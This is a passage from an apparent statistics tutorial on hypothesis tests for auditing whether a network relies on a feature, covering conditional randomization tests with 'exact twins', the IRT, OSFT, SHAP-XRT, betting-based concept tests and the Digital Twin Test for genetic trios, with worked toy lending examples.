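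Label anchoring therefore misses a feature that the network uses to no benefit. Suppose the lender runs network B and the amount an applicant repays is x2 plus noise with variance σ², so repayment depends only on income and noise. On real applicants, the network's mean squared error is 0.4 + σ², where 0.4 is the variance of x1 − x2. Switching to exact twins changes the scores by 0.68 on average, but the expected error stays the same because the redrawn postcode is just as closely related to income as the real one.

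The test can also miss a feature that the network uses badly. Suppose people in prosperous postcodes repay more at a given income, but the network has learned to score them lower. Its error is then larger with the real postcodes than with the redrawn ones. The holdout test rejects only when the error is smaller on the real inputs, so it will almost never reject in this case.

If the twins are exact, a rejection supports two conclusions. The first is that postcode carries information about repayment beyond the other features, since otherwise a rejection would be rare. The second is that the network's output responds to postcode, since otherwise all the errors would tie and the p-value would be 1. Neither conclusion means that living in a certain postcode causes people to repay. Burk and colleagues give the same warning about feature importance in general.

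### Pairing each input with its own twin

The auditor can also use the network's output on each applicant's real input as the baseline and measure how the output changes on that applicant's twin. The two inputs differ in only one feature, so any change must be due to that feature.

Written as a CRT, this is a test of the on-support null. The outcome is the recorded output, and the statistic T is minus the average distance between the recorded outputs and the outputs that the network gives with a particular column of postcodes. With the real postcodes, T is always 0, the highest value it can take. With redrawn postcodes it is below 0 as soon as one output changes. The p-value is therefore

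p = (1 + number of sets of twins in which no output changes) / (K + 1).

If the on-support null is true, exact twins never change an output, so the p-value is always 1 and the false positive rate is zero. For network B, every set of twins changes some output, even if the sample is a single applicant, so the p-value falls to its minimum of 1 / (K + 1). That minimum depends only on how many twins the auditor made and doesn't measure how strongly the network relies on postcode.

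A better statistic would not help. Katsevich and Ramdas showed that the most powerful statistic is the likelihood. When the outcomes are a deterministic network's outputs, the likelihood is 1 if running the network on a column of postcodes reproduces all of them and 0 otherwise, so it only checks whether any output changes.

The p-value can even be misleading. Suppose an auditor tests network C on 1,000 applicants with 99 sets of twins. There is roughly a one in five chance that at least one of the 99,000 twins has a large mismatch and receives the bonus. If one does, that single changed output disproves the on-support null, because exact twins cannot change an output under that null. But the p-value will usually be (1 + 98) / 100 = 0.99, because no output changes in the other 98 sets, and a p-value that high looks like no evidence against the null.

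### A null hypothesis that is almost always false

Burns and colleagues object that it is pointless to test whether a network's output is conditionally independent of a feature. The output of a dense network, in which every input feeds into every unit of the next layer, is a deterministic function of all the features. Changing any feature will therefore change the output numerically, so they write that the null hypothesis "will always be false".

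"Always" is slightly too strong, as network A shows, but a trained network would rarely ignore an input so completely. Training starts from random weights, and the weights on a useless feature usually end up close to zero but not exactly zero. Redrawing the postcode might then change a score from 0.6100000 to 0.6100003. That change refutes the on-support null, though no lender or applicant would care about it. The null can still be false if we compare only decisions, because an applicant whose score is right at the cut-off may switch from approval to refusal.

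Burns and colleagues respond by testing a different null hypothesis, one about a particular input. They compare the output on that real input with the outputs on copies whose replacement values come from a distribution the analyst regards as uninformative, and test whether the real output is unusually large. The replacement distribution has to differ from the true conditional distribution. Otherwise, by the argument about unpaired comparisons, the real and replaced outputs would have the same distribution, and the new null hypothesis would be true of every network. In one of their simulations, each feature has a 30% chance of coming from a normal distribution centred on 4 and otherwise comes from one centred on 0. The replacements always come from the distribution centred on 0.

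An auditor who wants to know about the network as a whole can keep the exact twins and the pairing, but measure how large the output changes are and how many applicants they affect instead of testing whether any change exists. Paired outputs measure both directly. The objection shows that the existence of a change is uninteresting, but it doesn't rule out these measurements.

### How large the changes are, and how common

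The simplest measures are the average absolute change in output and the share of applicants whose output changes by more than some amount δ. The auditor has to choose δ on practical grounds and could set it to one point on the lender's scale, or could count changed decisions instead.

Engineers use a third measure, the total Sobol' index, to find which inputs a computer simulation is sensitive to. A feature's index is the average variance of the output given all the other features, divided by the output's overall variance. Huang and Joseph (2024), in *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices*, review an estimator that uses a paired comparison. For each applicant, it draws two values of the feature from its conditional distribution, runs the function on both, and takes half the squared difference between the outputs. The average over applicants estimates the numerator. The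 real postcode is a draw from the conditional distribution, so an applicant and an exact twin provide the two values.

For the toy networks in the normal population, the three measures are:

| Network | Average absolute change | Share of applicants with a change | Total Sobol' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.68 | 100% | 0.36 |
| C | 0.00002 | 0.0004% | 0.00005 |

Network B's index may seem low for a network that uses only postcode, but the index excludes whatever income could have supplied instead. Hart and Gremaud explain that it is the squared error, relative to the output's variance, of the best possible approximation of the function that doesn't use the feature. Someone who knew only incomes could guess B's output as 0.8 · x2, with a mean squared error of 0.36.

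An average can hide large effects on a few inputs. For Network C, the average change and the index are both practically zero, but the few applicants affected gain or lose five standard deviations. Hart and Gremaud warn of a related problem when engineers simplify a model by replacing a low-index feature with a guess based on the other features. The error can be large if the function changes sharply on rare inputs and the replacement makes those inputs more common.

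Statisticians have also moved from testing to measuring when studying real outcomes rather than a network's output. In *Floodgate*, Zhang and Janson (2020) call measuring how important a variable is more informative than testing whether it is important at all. Their measure is also half the average squared difference between two conditional draws, but it uses the true average outcome for each combination of features instead of the network's output. Those averages are unknown, so they needed a special method to put a lower confidence bound on the measure. An auditor can run the network, and so can estimate the measure by averaging over the pairs.

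### What a sample of pairs can establish

The auditor can see whether the output changed for each pair without using statistics. Generalizing from the sampled applicants to all the applicants the lender might score requires sampling theory.

Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 independently sampled applicants with one exact twin each, and no output changes by more than δ. If such changes occurred with probability q, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − q)^1000, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.3%. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such pairs would show such a change. For n pairs, the limit is about 3 / n. Making ten twins for each of 100 applicants is not equivalent, because the result may depend on the incomes those 100 people happen to have.

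Finding no changes in a sample does not rule out rare ones. Network C's output changes in about four pairs per million. By the same arithmetic, the auditor would need about 700,000 applicants without a single change to bring the upper limit down to that rate.

Sampling theory is just as useful when some outputs change. If 12 outputs out of 1,000 change by more than δ, a 95% confidence interval for the frequency runs from about 0.6% to 2.1%. For network B, 1,000 pairs would be enough to estimate the average change of 0.68 to within about 0.03.

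Averages require more caution than frequencies because the sample could miss a very rare, very large change. A limited scale solves this problem. If scores run from 0 to 100 and none of 1,000 pairs shows a change above δ, the average change is at most δ plus about 0.3 points, because at most 0.3% of pairs can exceed δ and none can change by more than 100 points.

An auditor who still wants a hypothesis test can choose a null hypothesis that might well be true, such as "redrawing the postcode changes the decision for at most 1% of applicants". With 1,000 pairs, 16 or more changed decisions would reject it at the 5% level. A regulator could set the 1% limit in advance, and a network with tiny non-zero weights on postcode could still pass the test.

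Pairing is less reliable when the output is random, as with a chatbot that picks its words partly by chance. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* proves this for a model with K possible answers. Suppose the model gives each answer with equal probability on every real input. On each altered input it always gives one fixed answer, which varies from input to input without any pattern. If the auditor sees only one response to each altered input, these responses look exactly like random answers. No test can then guarantee more power than its false positive rate, even with unlimited responses to the real inputs. A second response to each altered input would expose the difference, because the two responses would always match. The model's answer probabilities would also expose it.

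## Tests on a single input and what a surprising output shows

An applicant with a low score may ask whether postcode affected that score. The auditor can't tell from an average over all applicants, as the example of network C showed, but could run the network on several twins of this applicant and see how the score changes. Several methods turn that comparison into a hypothesis test, usually to decide which of an input's many features to report as important.

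### The Interpretability Randomization Test

The single-input test that Burns and colleagues proposed is called the Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT). Its null hypothesis is that the network's output on the real input comes from the same distribution as its outputs on copies with a replacement value for the tested feature. The distribution of the replacements may depend on the other features. The test works like this:

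1. Choose a number T to compute from the output, such as the applicant's score or the probability that an image shows a dog.
2. Compute T on the real input.
3. Draw K replacement values for the tested feature, keep everything else, and compute T on each of the K copies.
4. Set p = (1 + number of copies whose T is at least as large as the real T) / (K + 1).

If an applicant scores 71 and two of 99 copies score 71 or more, then p = 3 / 100 = 0.03. To test for an unusually low score, the auditor would use minus the score as T. The IRT uses the same formula as the CRT, but it ranks outputs for one applicant instead of statistics that each summarise a whole dataset.

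An image has many patches and a review has many words, so the analyst usually runs many tests and wants to control the false discovery rate. The p-values for one input's features all involve the same real output, so they may depend on each other in ways the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee does not cover. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure allows any dependence, but it divides the target rate by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. With 222 tests the divisor is about 6, so a target of 20% becomes 3.3%.

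The IRT is slow for the same reason that the CRT is slow when there are many features. With 222 tests and a 20% target, even Benjamini–Hochberg requires at least 1,109 replacements per feature, or about 246,000 in total.

Burns and colleagues therefore proposed the One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT), which needs less computation because it draws only one replacement per feature. For each feature, the analyst subtracts T on the copy from T on the real input. If the null hypothesis is true, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the analyst can set a threshold by the same rule as for knockoffs and report the features whose differences reach it.

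This rule controls the false discovery rate if the signs of the differences for unimportant features behave like independent coin tosses. Features of the same input can violate this condition, because an unusually high real output makes most of the differences positive. An analyst can still get a weaker guarantee by testing one feature at a time across many independent inputs and then pooling the lists of discoveries for N features. The pooled false discovery rate is at most N times the target, because the false share of the pooled list cannot exceed the sum of the false shares of the separate lists.

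### What the tests selected

In simulations with a target false discovery rate of 0.2, both tests generally had high power compared with existing explanation methods. The exception was a discontinuous model with correlated inputs, where power was close to zero. This may be because correlation keeps the replacement values close to the originals, and a discontinuous model's output stays the same unless a value crosses one of its jumps.

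Burns and colleagues then tested an image classifier on 50 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They drew 222 patches by hand and replaced each one using a model that fills in missing parts of an image. The test selected 72 of the patches. When they repeated the test after shifts of one pixel, the overlap between the selections was 0.749. Some of the disagreement may come from the random replacements rather than the shift.

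They also tested a network that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative. The test selected about 4% of 95,518 words, or roughly 3,800. The selections in both studies can look sensible or strange, but nobody can calculate how many were false because nobody knows which patches or words the networks relied on.

The test made one selection that looked strange, a patch of sky in a photograph of an airship. The filling model had filled that patch badly, which changed the classifier's output.

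This result was correct under the null hypothesis as stated. The null compares the real output with outputs on whatever the generator produces, and for this patch the two did differ. The test's guarantee holds however bad the replacements are, because the null is defined by the generator's own distribution. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the classifier recognises airships by this piece of sky.

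### With exact twins, rejections are rare for every network

A natural way to avoid such accidents would be to use a perfect generator, which draws from the true conditional distribution. But the IRT then has a different problem. Suppose the auditor picks an applicant at random and makes K exact twins:

1. Fix the applicant's other features, such as income, at their observed values.
2. The applicant's real postcode is one draw from the conditional distribution of postcode given those features.
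3. Each twin's postcode is another independent draw from the same distribution, so the K + 1 postcodes are exchangeable.
4. The network is a fixed function, so its K + 1 outputs are exchangeable too.
5. The real output is therefore equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and ties can only raise the p-value. The probability that p is 0.05 or less is at most 5%.

No step requires the network to ignore postcode, so at the 5% level the auditor will reject for at most 5% of applicants on average, however much the network uses it. As in the unpaired comparison, nothing links the outputs to the real postcode.

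For network B, which outputs the postcode itself, the test rejects for the 5% of applicants whose postcodes are highest for their income. Their postcodes are about 1.0 or more above the average for their income, since 1.645 × 0.6 is about 0.99. The test does not reject for the other 95%, although postcode determined their scores too.

The strength of the effect doesn't change the p-value either. Among people with the same income, a network that outputs income plus 0.0001 times postcode ranks postcodes exactly as network B does, so every applicant gets the same p-value under both networks.

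The test can miss even a network that bases every decision on postcode. Suppose a lender's network approves applicants whose postcode is above average for their income. An approved applicant ties with about half of the twins, so p is about 0.5 and the test almost never rejects the null hypothesis.

Whether these rejections are errors depends on the null hypothesis. If it is about a randomly drawn applicant, exact twins make it true for every network, so every rejection is a false positive. An auditor who tested 1,000 applicants and controlled the false discovery rate at 20% would report nothing in at least 80% of such audits, because any list would consist entirely of false discoveries. Teneggi and colleagues instead treat the input as fixed. Their null hypothesis is that every possible replacement gives this applicant's own score, which is false for network B. The rejections are then correct,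 but the test's average power is no higher than the allowed false positive rate.

The OSFT has the same limit. With exact twins and random applicants, the difference between the real output and the twin's output is symmetric around zero for every network.

A rejection for one applicant can still be useful, because it means that the score is unusually high among people with the same other features, and that the postcode made it so. The test could never reject for network A, because all the outputs would tie and p would be 1. For network C, the test picks out almost exactly the applicants who receive the bonus. Such an applicant will usually have no twin that also receives it, so with 99 twins the p-value is 0.01.

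The 5% limit depends on choosing the input, the feature and T without looking at the real value. An auditor who first checks whether each score is high or low for the applicant's income, and then tests in that direction, will reject for 10% of applicants under network B. A similar problem arises when a person draws a patch around a dog's face because the face is there. The real contents of that patch are not a random draw given the surroundings, since the person would not have chosen a patch of empty grass. Testing the probability of whichever class the network predicted for the real image can cause the same problem.

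### An uninformative generator gives the test power

Burns and colleagues gained power by deliberately choosing a generator that differs from the data. In the simulation mentioned earlier, 30% of the real values come from a normal distribution centred on 4. The rest, like all the replacements, come from one centred on 0. If the network's output rises with the tested feature and K is large, the test rejects at the 5% level whenever the real value is above about 1.64.

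The test rejects 5% of the values from the distribution centred on 0 and 99% of those from the one centred on 4, so the overall rejection rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 99%, or about 33%. If the replacements came from the true mixture instead, the test would reject only values above about 4.97. The overall rejection rate would fall to 5%, and the test would miss five out of six values from the distribution centred on 4.

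So a rejection means that this value is unusual compared with the replacements and that the output reflects it. The test will rarely select a value that looks like a typical replacement, even if the network relies on the feature completely, and it will not select an unusual value if the network ignores it.

This can be worth knowing. In a film review, "dreadful" explains a low rating more usefully than "the" does, even if changing either word would alter the output slightly. But the answer depends on the analyst's choice of comparison. An applicant's postcode may stand out among postcodes from the whole country but look ordinary among those of people with similar incomes. Two auditors could reach opposite results for the same applicant without either making a mistake, so each should state where the replacements came from.

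The p-value doesn't show whether the analyst intended a difference or the generator introduced it by accident. The OSFT selected the patch of sky in the airship photograph because of an accidental difference. If the generator matched the data perfectly, and the photographs and patches were chosen without regard to their contents, the OSFT would usually select nothing. It therefore probably selected the 72 patches because of some mismatch or because of how the patches and T were chosen.

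A rejection, like an unpaired difference, still disproves the function null if the replacements change only the tested feature. It disproves the on-support null only if the replacements are values that occur with the other features. A badly filled patch of sky may not meet that condition.

### Keeping only some of the other features

The IRT keeps every feature except the tested one. Teneggi and colleagues generalise it in a test called SHAP-XRT, which keeps only a chosen subset C of the other features. The null hypothesis is that the distribution of the network's output is the same whether or not the tested feature also keeps its real value. Features without a fixed value receive random reference values, drawn from their conditional distribution given the values that are kept. The steps are:

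1. Make L inputs that keep the features in C and the tested feature, and draw reference values for the rest.
2. Run the network on these inputs and combine the L outputs into a statistic, such as their mean.
3. Make L inputs that keep only the features in C, drawing everything else, and compute the same statistic.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are K such groups.
5. Rank the first statistic among the others to get a p-value, as in the IRT.

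When C contains all the other features, the first group contains only the real input, and the test becomes the IRT. When C is smaller, the null hypothesis can be false even if the network doesn't use the tested feature. For example, network A outputs income and ignores postcode. Suppose C is empty. If postcode keeps its real value x1, the reference incomes have mean 0.8 · x1 and variance 0.36. If postcode is also redrawn, they have mean 0 and variance 1. The output distribution changes because postcode is correlated with income.

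Conditional Shapley values give credit to unused features for the same reason, and the two methods are closely related. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average, over all subsets C of the other features, of how much the expected output changes when the feature joins the subset. Teneggi and colleagues proved that this change, γ, bounds the expected p-value when outputs lie between 0 and 1 and L = 1.

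Let D, with mean γ, be the output with the tested feature kept minus the output without it. When K is large, the expected p-value is the probability that D is zero or less, which is the probability that 1 − D is at least 1. Since 1 − D is never negative and has mean 1 − γ, this probability is at most 1 − γ, which gives the upper limit. When γ is negative, the expected p-value is at least γ², by a slightly longer argument.

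For a test at level α, this gives three ranges:

| Contribution γ | Range at the 5% level | Expected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| above 1 − α | above 0.95 | below α |
| between −√α and 1 − α | from −0.22 to 0.95 | may be on either side of α |
| below −√α | below −0.22 | above α |

Most contributions in practice probably fall in the middle range. If the output is always 0.2 without the feature and always 0.8 with it, the contribution is 0.6, and the theorem guarantees only that the expected p-value is at most 0.4. But the actual p-value is always 1 / (K + 1), the smallest possible.

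The test in the last row detects only increases in the output, so a feature that strongly lowers the output gets a large p-value. But any non-zero γ means the two output distributions have different means, which already disproves the null hypothesis. The p-value therefore adds nothing when γ is known exactly. If γ has to be estimated from samples, a confidence interval would show both its direction and its size.

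Teneggi and colleagues also combine the tests for all subsets by averaging their p-values with the Shapley weights. Doubling this average gives a valid p-value for the hypothesis that the feature makes no difference for any subset. The expected p-value is at most about 2 × (1 − the Shapley value), so it is below 5% when the Shapley value is above 0.975.

A network that detects trophozoites, a stage of the malaria parasite, in images of blood smears shows how Shapley values and p-values can differ. Each image was divided into four quadrants, which served as the features. In an image with one infected quadrant, that quadrant had a Shapley value near 1 and all its p-values were near zero. In an image with two infected quadrants, each had a Shapley value of about 0.5. One infected quadrant was enough for a positive result, so each affected the result only when the other was hidden, and half of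 its tests rejected the null hypothesis. Both Shapley values were well below 0.975, although both quadrants clearly mattered.

The experiment used the average of the training images to cover hidden quadrants, instead of drawing random contents. Each test therefore compared two fixed outputs, and its p-value showed only whether the output had risen.

### More reference samples remove the limit

With L = 1 and randomly chosen applicants, SHAP-XRT rejects for at most 5% of applicants for every subset C, the same limit as the IRT. The applicant's postcode is a random draw given the features in C, and the reference values are a random draw given those features and the postcode, so together they are one draw of everything outside C. The comparison inputs are further draws of the same kind. The outputs are therefore exchangeable, which gives the 5% limit.

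The argument fails with several reference samples. The L inputs in the first group all share the applicant's real postcode, while those in each comparison group all have different postcodes. Averaging therefore smooths out the effect of postcode in the comparison groups but not in the first, so the groups are no longer exchangeable.

We can calculate the effect for network B when C contains income. Every input in the first group is the real applicant, so the average output is x1, which has a standard deviation of 0.6 around its expected value for that income. The average output of a comparison group has a standard deviation of only 0.6 / √L around the same value. With many comparison groups, the test at the 5% level rejects for these shares of applicants:

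| Reference samples L | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 43% |
| limit as L grows | 50% |

This is consistent with the proof that SHAP-XRT is valid. The null hypothesis in that proof is that the two output distributions are the same for a fixed applicant. When it is true, the false positive rate is at most 5% for any L. It is false for Network B, so the extra rejections are correct.

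But the shares in the table would be the same for the network that outputs income plus 0.0001 times postcode. Teneggi and colleagues note that as L grows, a test based on the mean gives the smallest possible p-value whenever the contribution is positive. The test rarely rejects with one reference sample, even when the effect is huge, and with very many it rejects for about half of applicants, even when the effect is tiny. The number of rejections therefore doesn't show how strongly the network uses postcode in either case.

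Drawing one new postcode for each comparison group and using it for all L inputs in that group would make the groups exchangeable again, which would bring the rejection rate back to at most 5%.

An auditor can also get many outputs for one input by repeating the same prompt to a chatbot whose responses vary randomly. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the responses to an original prompt with those to an altered one. The method works with any alteration and needs only the ability to sample responses. It gives a p-value and an effect size, which measures how far the distribution of responses has shifted. The effect size is needed because, with enough responses, even a very small shift can give a small p-value.

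### Testing concepts by betting

A radiologist may care more about whether a network considered the size of a lung nodule than about which pixels it used. Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, trained a deep model to learn concepts from images and used knockoffs to select the ones that mattered for classification. Teneggi and Sulam let the user name the concepts. They measure how much of a concept an image contains with a vision-language model such as CLIP, which converts images and phrases into comparable lists of numbers. They define three null hypotheses:

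- The global null is that, across images, the network's output is independent of the concept.
- The global conditional null is that the output is independent of the concept once the other concepts are known. For example, "stick" may be associated with the output for "dog" across all images but add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known.
- The local conditional null is about one image. It says that fixing the concept at its observed level does not change the distribution of the output, given the observed levels of some chosen set of other concepts.

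They test these by betting. A gambler starts with wealth 1 and bets repeatedly against the null hypothesis, never risking more than the current wealth. If the null is true, each bet is fair, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a gambler who stopped at 20 would have an expected wealth above 1. Rejecting the null when wealth reaches 20 keeps the false positive rate at 5% or less, even though the gambler checks after every bet. A gambler who stakes half their wealth each time, and gains the amount staked with each win, would need eight wins in a row to reach 20, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

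For the global conditional null, each new image provides one bet. The tester records the network's output and the image's concept levels, then redraws the level of the tested concept given the others. Using a scoring rule learned from earlier images, the tester rates how well the output fits the real levels and the redrawn ones. The payoff is the difference between the two ratings, squeezed between −1 and 1. If the null is true, the real and redrawn levels are interchangeable, so the average payoff is zero.

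*Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* tests the label null in a similar way, by comparing a model's loss on the real feature with its loss on a redrawn one.

A betting test needs only one redraw per image, whereas a CRT typically redraws the whole dataset about 100 times. It can also stop early when the evidence is strong, so Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly their tests reject. To control the false discovery rate, they require more wealth when testing many concepts. With 20 concepts and a 5% target, the first concept reported must reach a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third about 133. This controls the rate however the tests depend on each other.

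The scoring rule affects only power, but the effect can be large. In simulations with a known conditional distribution, a rule that could detect only simple linear patterns almost never rejected the global conditional null, however strong the dependence. A more flexible rule detected the dependence, and did so faster as it grew stronger.

Teneggi and Sulam then tested eight vision-language models on photographs of animals. For each of ten species, they chose ten concepts that people had marked as present and ten that were absent, then checked whether the ten top-ranked concepts were the present ones. The average F1 score, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.65 for the global test, 0.57 for the global conditional test, and 0.53 for a simpler method that replaces the network's classifier with a linear model. The standard deviations were between 0.11 and 0.14.

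This scoring assumes that absent concepts should not matter to the network. But the tests also count a concept as important if it lowers the output, and a network could reasonably lower its score for "giraffe" when it detects flippers. A low F1 score may therefore mean that the human labels poorly reflect what the network uses.

The local test agreed more closely with human labels. On 100 photographs of birds, its average F1 score was 0.93 when it took one or two other concepts into account and 0.88 with four. It also found concepts that mattered for one image but not in general. For example, "fishing" was important for a photograph of a springer spaniel in water, though it may not matter for most photographs of spaniels.

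The two global tests keep the output from the real image, and the local test on photographs uses the stored representations of other real images with similar concept levels. Because none of these tests edits a concept in an image and runs the network again, they can detect a concept that is associated with the output but has no effect on it.

In one experiment, Teneggi and Sulam trained a network to count coloured digits in images, where the number of red threes depended on the numbers of orange threes and green fives. The network was more than 99% accurate. The local test found that green fives were important to the network's count of red threes in images that also contained orange threes. A heat map of the pixels that influenced the count highlighted only the red threes, which Teneggi and Sulam regard as a shortcoming of the heat map.

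But a network that counted red threes perfectly and ignored green fives would give the same test result, because the number of red threes in these images depends on the green fives. The test has found a relationship in the data, and the heat map may be right about the network. The tester could distinguish a perfect counter from a network that uses the fives as a clue by also holding the number of red threes fixed. Only the second network's output could then change with the number of green fives.

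## Twins drawn from a known random mechanism

An exact twin requires the true conditional distribution of the tested feature, which investigators usually have to estimate from data. In two situations they already know it because a known random process set the feature. In genetic inheritance, a child receives some of each parent's genes at random. In a randomized experiment, the investigators set the feature with a random number generator.

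### Synthetic children of the same parents

Bates and colleagues used inheritance to look for stretches of DNA that affect a trait, such as autism. Their Digital Twin Test normally uses genetic records of trios, each made up of a child and both parents. It also works with records of only one parent if the twins keep the DNA that the child inherited from the other parent.

Everyone has two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. A mother has two copies as well, and the one she passes on is a patchwork of them. It follows one of her copies for a long stretch, then switches to the other. Geneticists describe this with a hidden Markov model, which combines a hidden random sequence, in which each step depends only on the one before, with an observed value at each step. Here the steps are sites where people's DNA commonly differs, and the hidden sequence is which of the mother's copies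 the child's chromosome follows:

1. At the first site, it follows either copy with probability 1/2.
2. At each later site, it stays on the same copy with probability (1 + e^(−2d)) / 2, where d is the known genetic distance from the previous site. Otherwise it switches.
3. The child receives whatever that copy contains at the site, apart from a new mutation about once in 100 million times.

Over a million DNA letters, d is about 0.01, so the chance of a switch is about 1%. Between distant sites, the chance approaches 50%. The father's contribution works the same way, independently of the mother's.

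Anyone who has the parents' chromosomes can therefore simulate further children of the same couple. To test whether a chromosome is related to a trait, the investigator runs a CRT with the parents' chromosomes held fixed. For each set of twins, they simulate a new version of the chromosome for every child from that child's parents, ignoring the child's trait, and recompute the statistic with the real traits. The statistic can come from a model trained on a larger dataset of unrelated people, who are easier to recruit than trios. The transmission disequilibrium test, an older method that counts how often children with a disease inherit a particular genetic variant, is a special case of the Digital Twin Test, except that its p-value is approximate.

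### Why confounders drop out

Suppose Europeans eat more dairy than East Asians, which raises their cholesterol, and some genetic variant is also more common among Europeans. The variant is then associated with high cholesterol even if it has no effect on it. Dairy consumption is a confounder, a variable that creates a misleading association.

Let A be the parents' chromosomes, X the child's chromosomes, and U some other variable. Bates and colleagues call U an external confounder if, given A, the distribution of X is the same for every value of U. The child's dairy consumption is an example. It may be correlated with ancestry, but once the parents' chromosomes are known, it gives no information about which parts they passed on.

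Their theorem is that any valid test of X ⊥ Y | A, where Y is the trait, is also a valid test of X ⊥ Y | (A, U), for every external confounder U. Nobody has to measure U or even think of it. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that X and Y are independent once A and U are known.
2. Because U is an external confounder, learning U does not change the distribution of X given A.
3. By step 1, learning Y as well does not change it either.
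4. So X ⊥ Y | A is also true, and a valid test at the 5% level rejects it at most 5% of the time.

The theorem covers the child's environment after conception, ancestry, place of residence, the parents' behaviour and their choice of each other as partners. Bates and colleagues name two exceptions. The first is radiation, which can cause mutations in a parent's eggs or sperm and so change what the child inherits, though they expect the effect on the test to be negligible. The second is DNA at unmeasured sites, which a child inherits together with the measured sites nearby. The test can also detect a variant that affects only who takes part in the study.

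Shuffling gives no such protection. Suppose everyone in one population has both the variant and the trait, and no one in another has either. Shuffling the variants among all the children breaks the association, so the real data stand out from the shuffled data. But parents in the first population can pass on only the variant, and parents in the second don't have it, so mutations aside, every twin is identical to the real child and the p-value is 1.

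In *Discussion on "Causal Inference in Genetic Trio Studies"*, Zhao (2021) describes the test as an instance of Mendelian randomization, which treats inheritance as a natural experiment. The term now usually refers to a different use of that experiment, in which genetic variants help measure the effect of something else, such as smoking, on a disease.

### Finding the right part of the chromosome

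A rejection means that something on the chromosome affects the trait, but it doesn't show where. Children inherit long stretches of the chromosome together, so a harmless variant can be associated with a harmful one far away.

Bates and colleagues simulated 2,500 people whose parents each had one British and one African parent, with a single causal site on chromosome 22. The transmission disequilibrium test, applied to each site separately, reported sites all along the chromosome, including sites 15 million letters from the cause, even at geneticists' strict threshold of 5 in 100 million. In a purely British population, it reported only sites near the cause. The distant reports were correct rejections of the chromosome-wide null hypothesis, but a reader would probably take them for separate causes.

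The local version of the test has a narrower null hypothesis, that a chosen region is unrelated to the trait given the parents' chromosomes and the rest of the child's DNA. The investigator redraws only the DNA in that region, so the twins match the child everywhere else.

This precision reduces statistical power. If a child's chromosome follows the same copy at both ends of the region, it almost certainly followed that copy throughout, so the twin is identical to the child and provides no information. Only switches between copies inside the region help, and 100,000 trios contain about 2,000 of them for a region of a million letters.

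In simulations with 2,500 trios, the chromosome-wide Digital Twin Test had more power than the transmission disequilibrium test, helped by a model trained on 7,500 other people. With 10,000 trios and 532 regions, the local test had about as much power as a method that is based on the transmission disequilibrium test and lacks the local test's guarantee. For a continuous trait, it had much less power than a standard family-based method unless the trait was highly heritable.

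They then applied the local test to 2,565 trios from autism research, using regions of different widths around one site that an earlier study had linked to autism:

| Width of region | p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 million letters | 0.237 |
| 2 million | 0.146 |
| 3 million | 0.100 |
| 4 million | 0.017 |
| 5 million | 0.024 |
| whole chromosome | 0.011 |

Bates and colleagues conclude that a causal variant lies near the site. The evidence is modest, and the result is not an independent replication because these trios were part of the earlier study. If the trios helped identify the site, the p-values may also be too small.

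The mechanism has to be right in detail. When Bates and colleagues simulated children without mutations but gave the twins a mutation rate of one in a million, the p-values for regions with no effect no longer had the correct distribution. The method also relies on software to work out which variants lie on the same copy of a chromosome, though this made practically no difference in a simulation.

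Like the earlier tests, this one does not measure effect size. *Identifying Causal Genotype–Phenotype Relationships for Population-Sampled Parent–Child Trios* uses the same natural experiment to estimate a variant's average causal effect.

### A correct distribution is only half of it

Inheritance provides the correct distribution of the child's DNA given the parents' DNA, which makes the p-value valid. It also makes the child's DNA independent of everything else that affects the trait, once the parents' DNA is known, which makes the conclusion causal. A perfect generator learned from data would provide the correct distribution but not this independence.

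Suppose half of the applicants at every income level have family wealth that the lender does not record. Of those with family wealth, 80% live in prosperous postcodes and 95% repay. Of the others, 20% live in prosperous postcodes and 75% repay. Within each group, the postcode makes no difference to repayment.

At every income level, then, half of the applicants live in prosperous postcodes. A perfect generator just tosses a fair coin. These are the repayment rates:

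| | Prosperous postcodes | Other postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 91% | 79% |
| Twins | 85% | 85% |

With enough records, the CRT will correctly reject the label null, because postcode carries information about repayment that income does not. But moving an applicant to another postcode would not change their chance of repaying.

If a housing lottery had assigned the postcodes, the generator would be the same fair coin, but family wealth would be equally common in both kinds of postcode, and the repayment rate would be 85% in each. The CRT would reject at most 5% of the time. The distribution of postcode given income is identical in the two cases, so the investigator cannot distinguish them by improving the generator and has to know how people came to live in their postcodes.

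A network's output depends only on its input, its weights and any randomness in how it produces the output. An auditor who controls all of these has no unmeasured confounders. But a company may add hidden instructions to the input or update the model between queries. If the auditor sent all the applications from one group on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, an update on Monday night could look like an effect of group membership.

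### Assigning the feature by lot

An auditor can avoid this problem by assigning the feature at random. Suppose the auditor writes eight loan applications, picks four at random to carry names from list A, and gives the other four names from list B. The network scores each application once. Those with A names score 78, 74, 71 and 66, and those with B names score 70, 65, 62 and 58. The averages are 72.25 and 63.75, a difference of 8.5 points.

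The applications differ in quality, so the A names may have been assigned to better ones by chance. To find out how easily that could happen, the auditor assumes, as the null hypothesis, that every application would have received the same score with a name from the other list. The scores would then be the same under any other assignment of names, so the auditor can calculate the difference for each assignment without running the network again.

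There are 70 ways to choose four applications out of eight. Only two give a difference of at least 8.5: the actual choice, and the one that replaces the application scoring 66 with the one scoring 70. So p = 2 / 70, or about 0.029. The formula has no added 1 here because the 70 already include the actual assignment. If the auditor had not decided beforehand to look for an advantage for A names, a difference of at least 8.5 in either direction would count, and p would be 4 / 70, or about 0.057.

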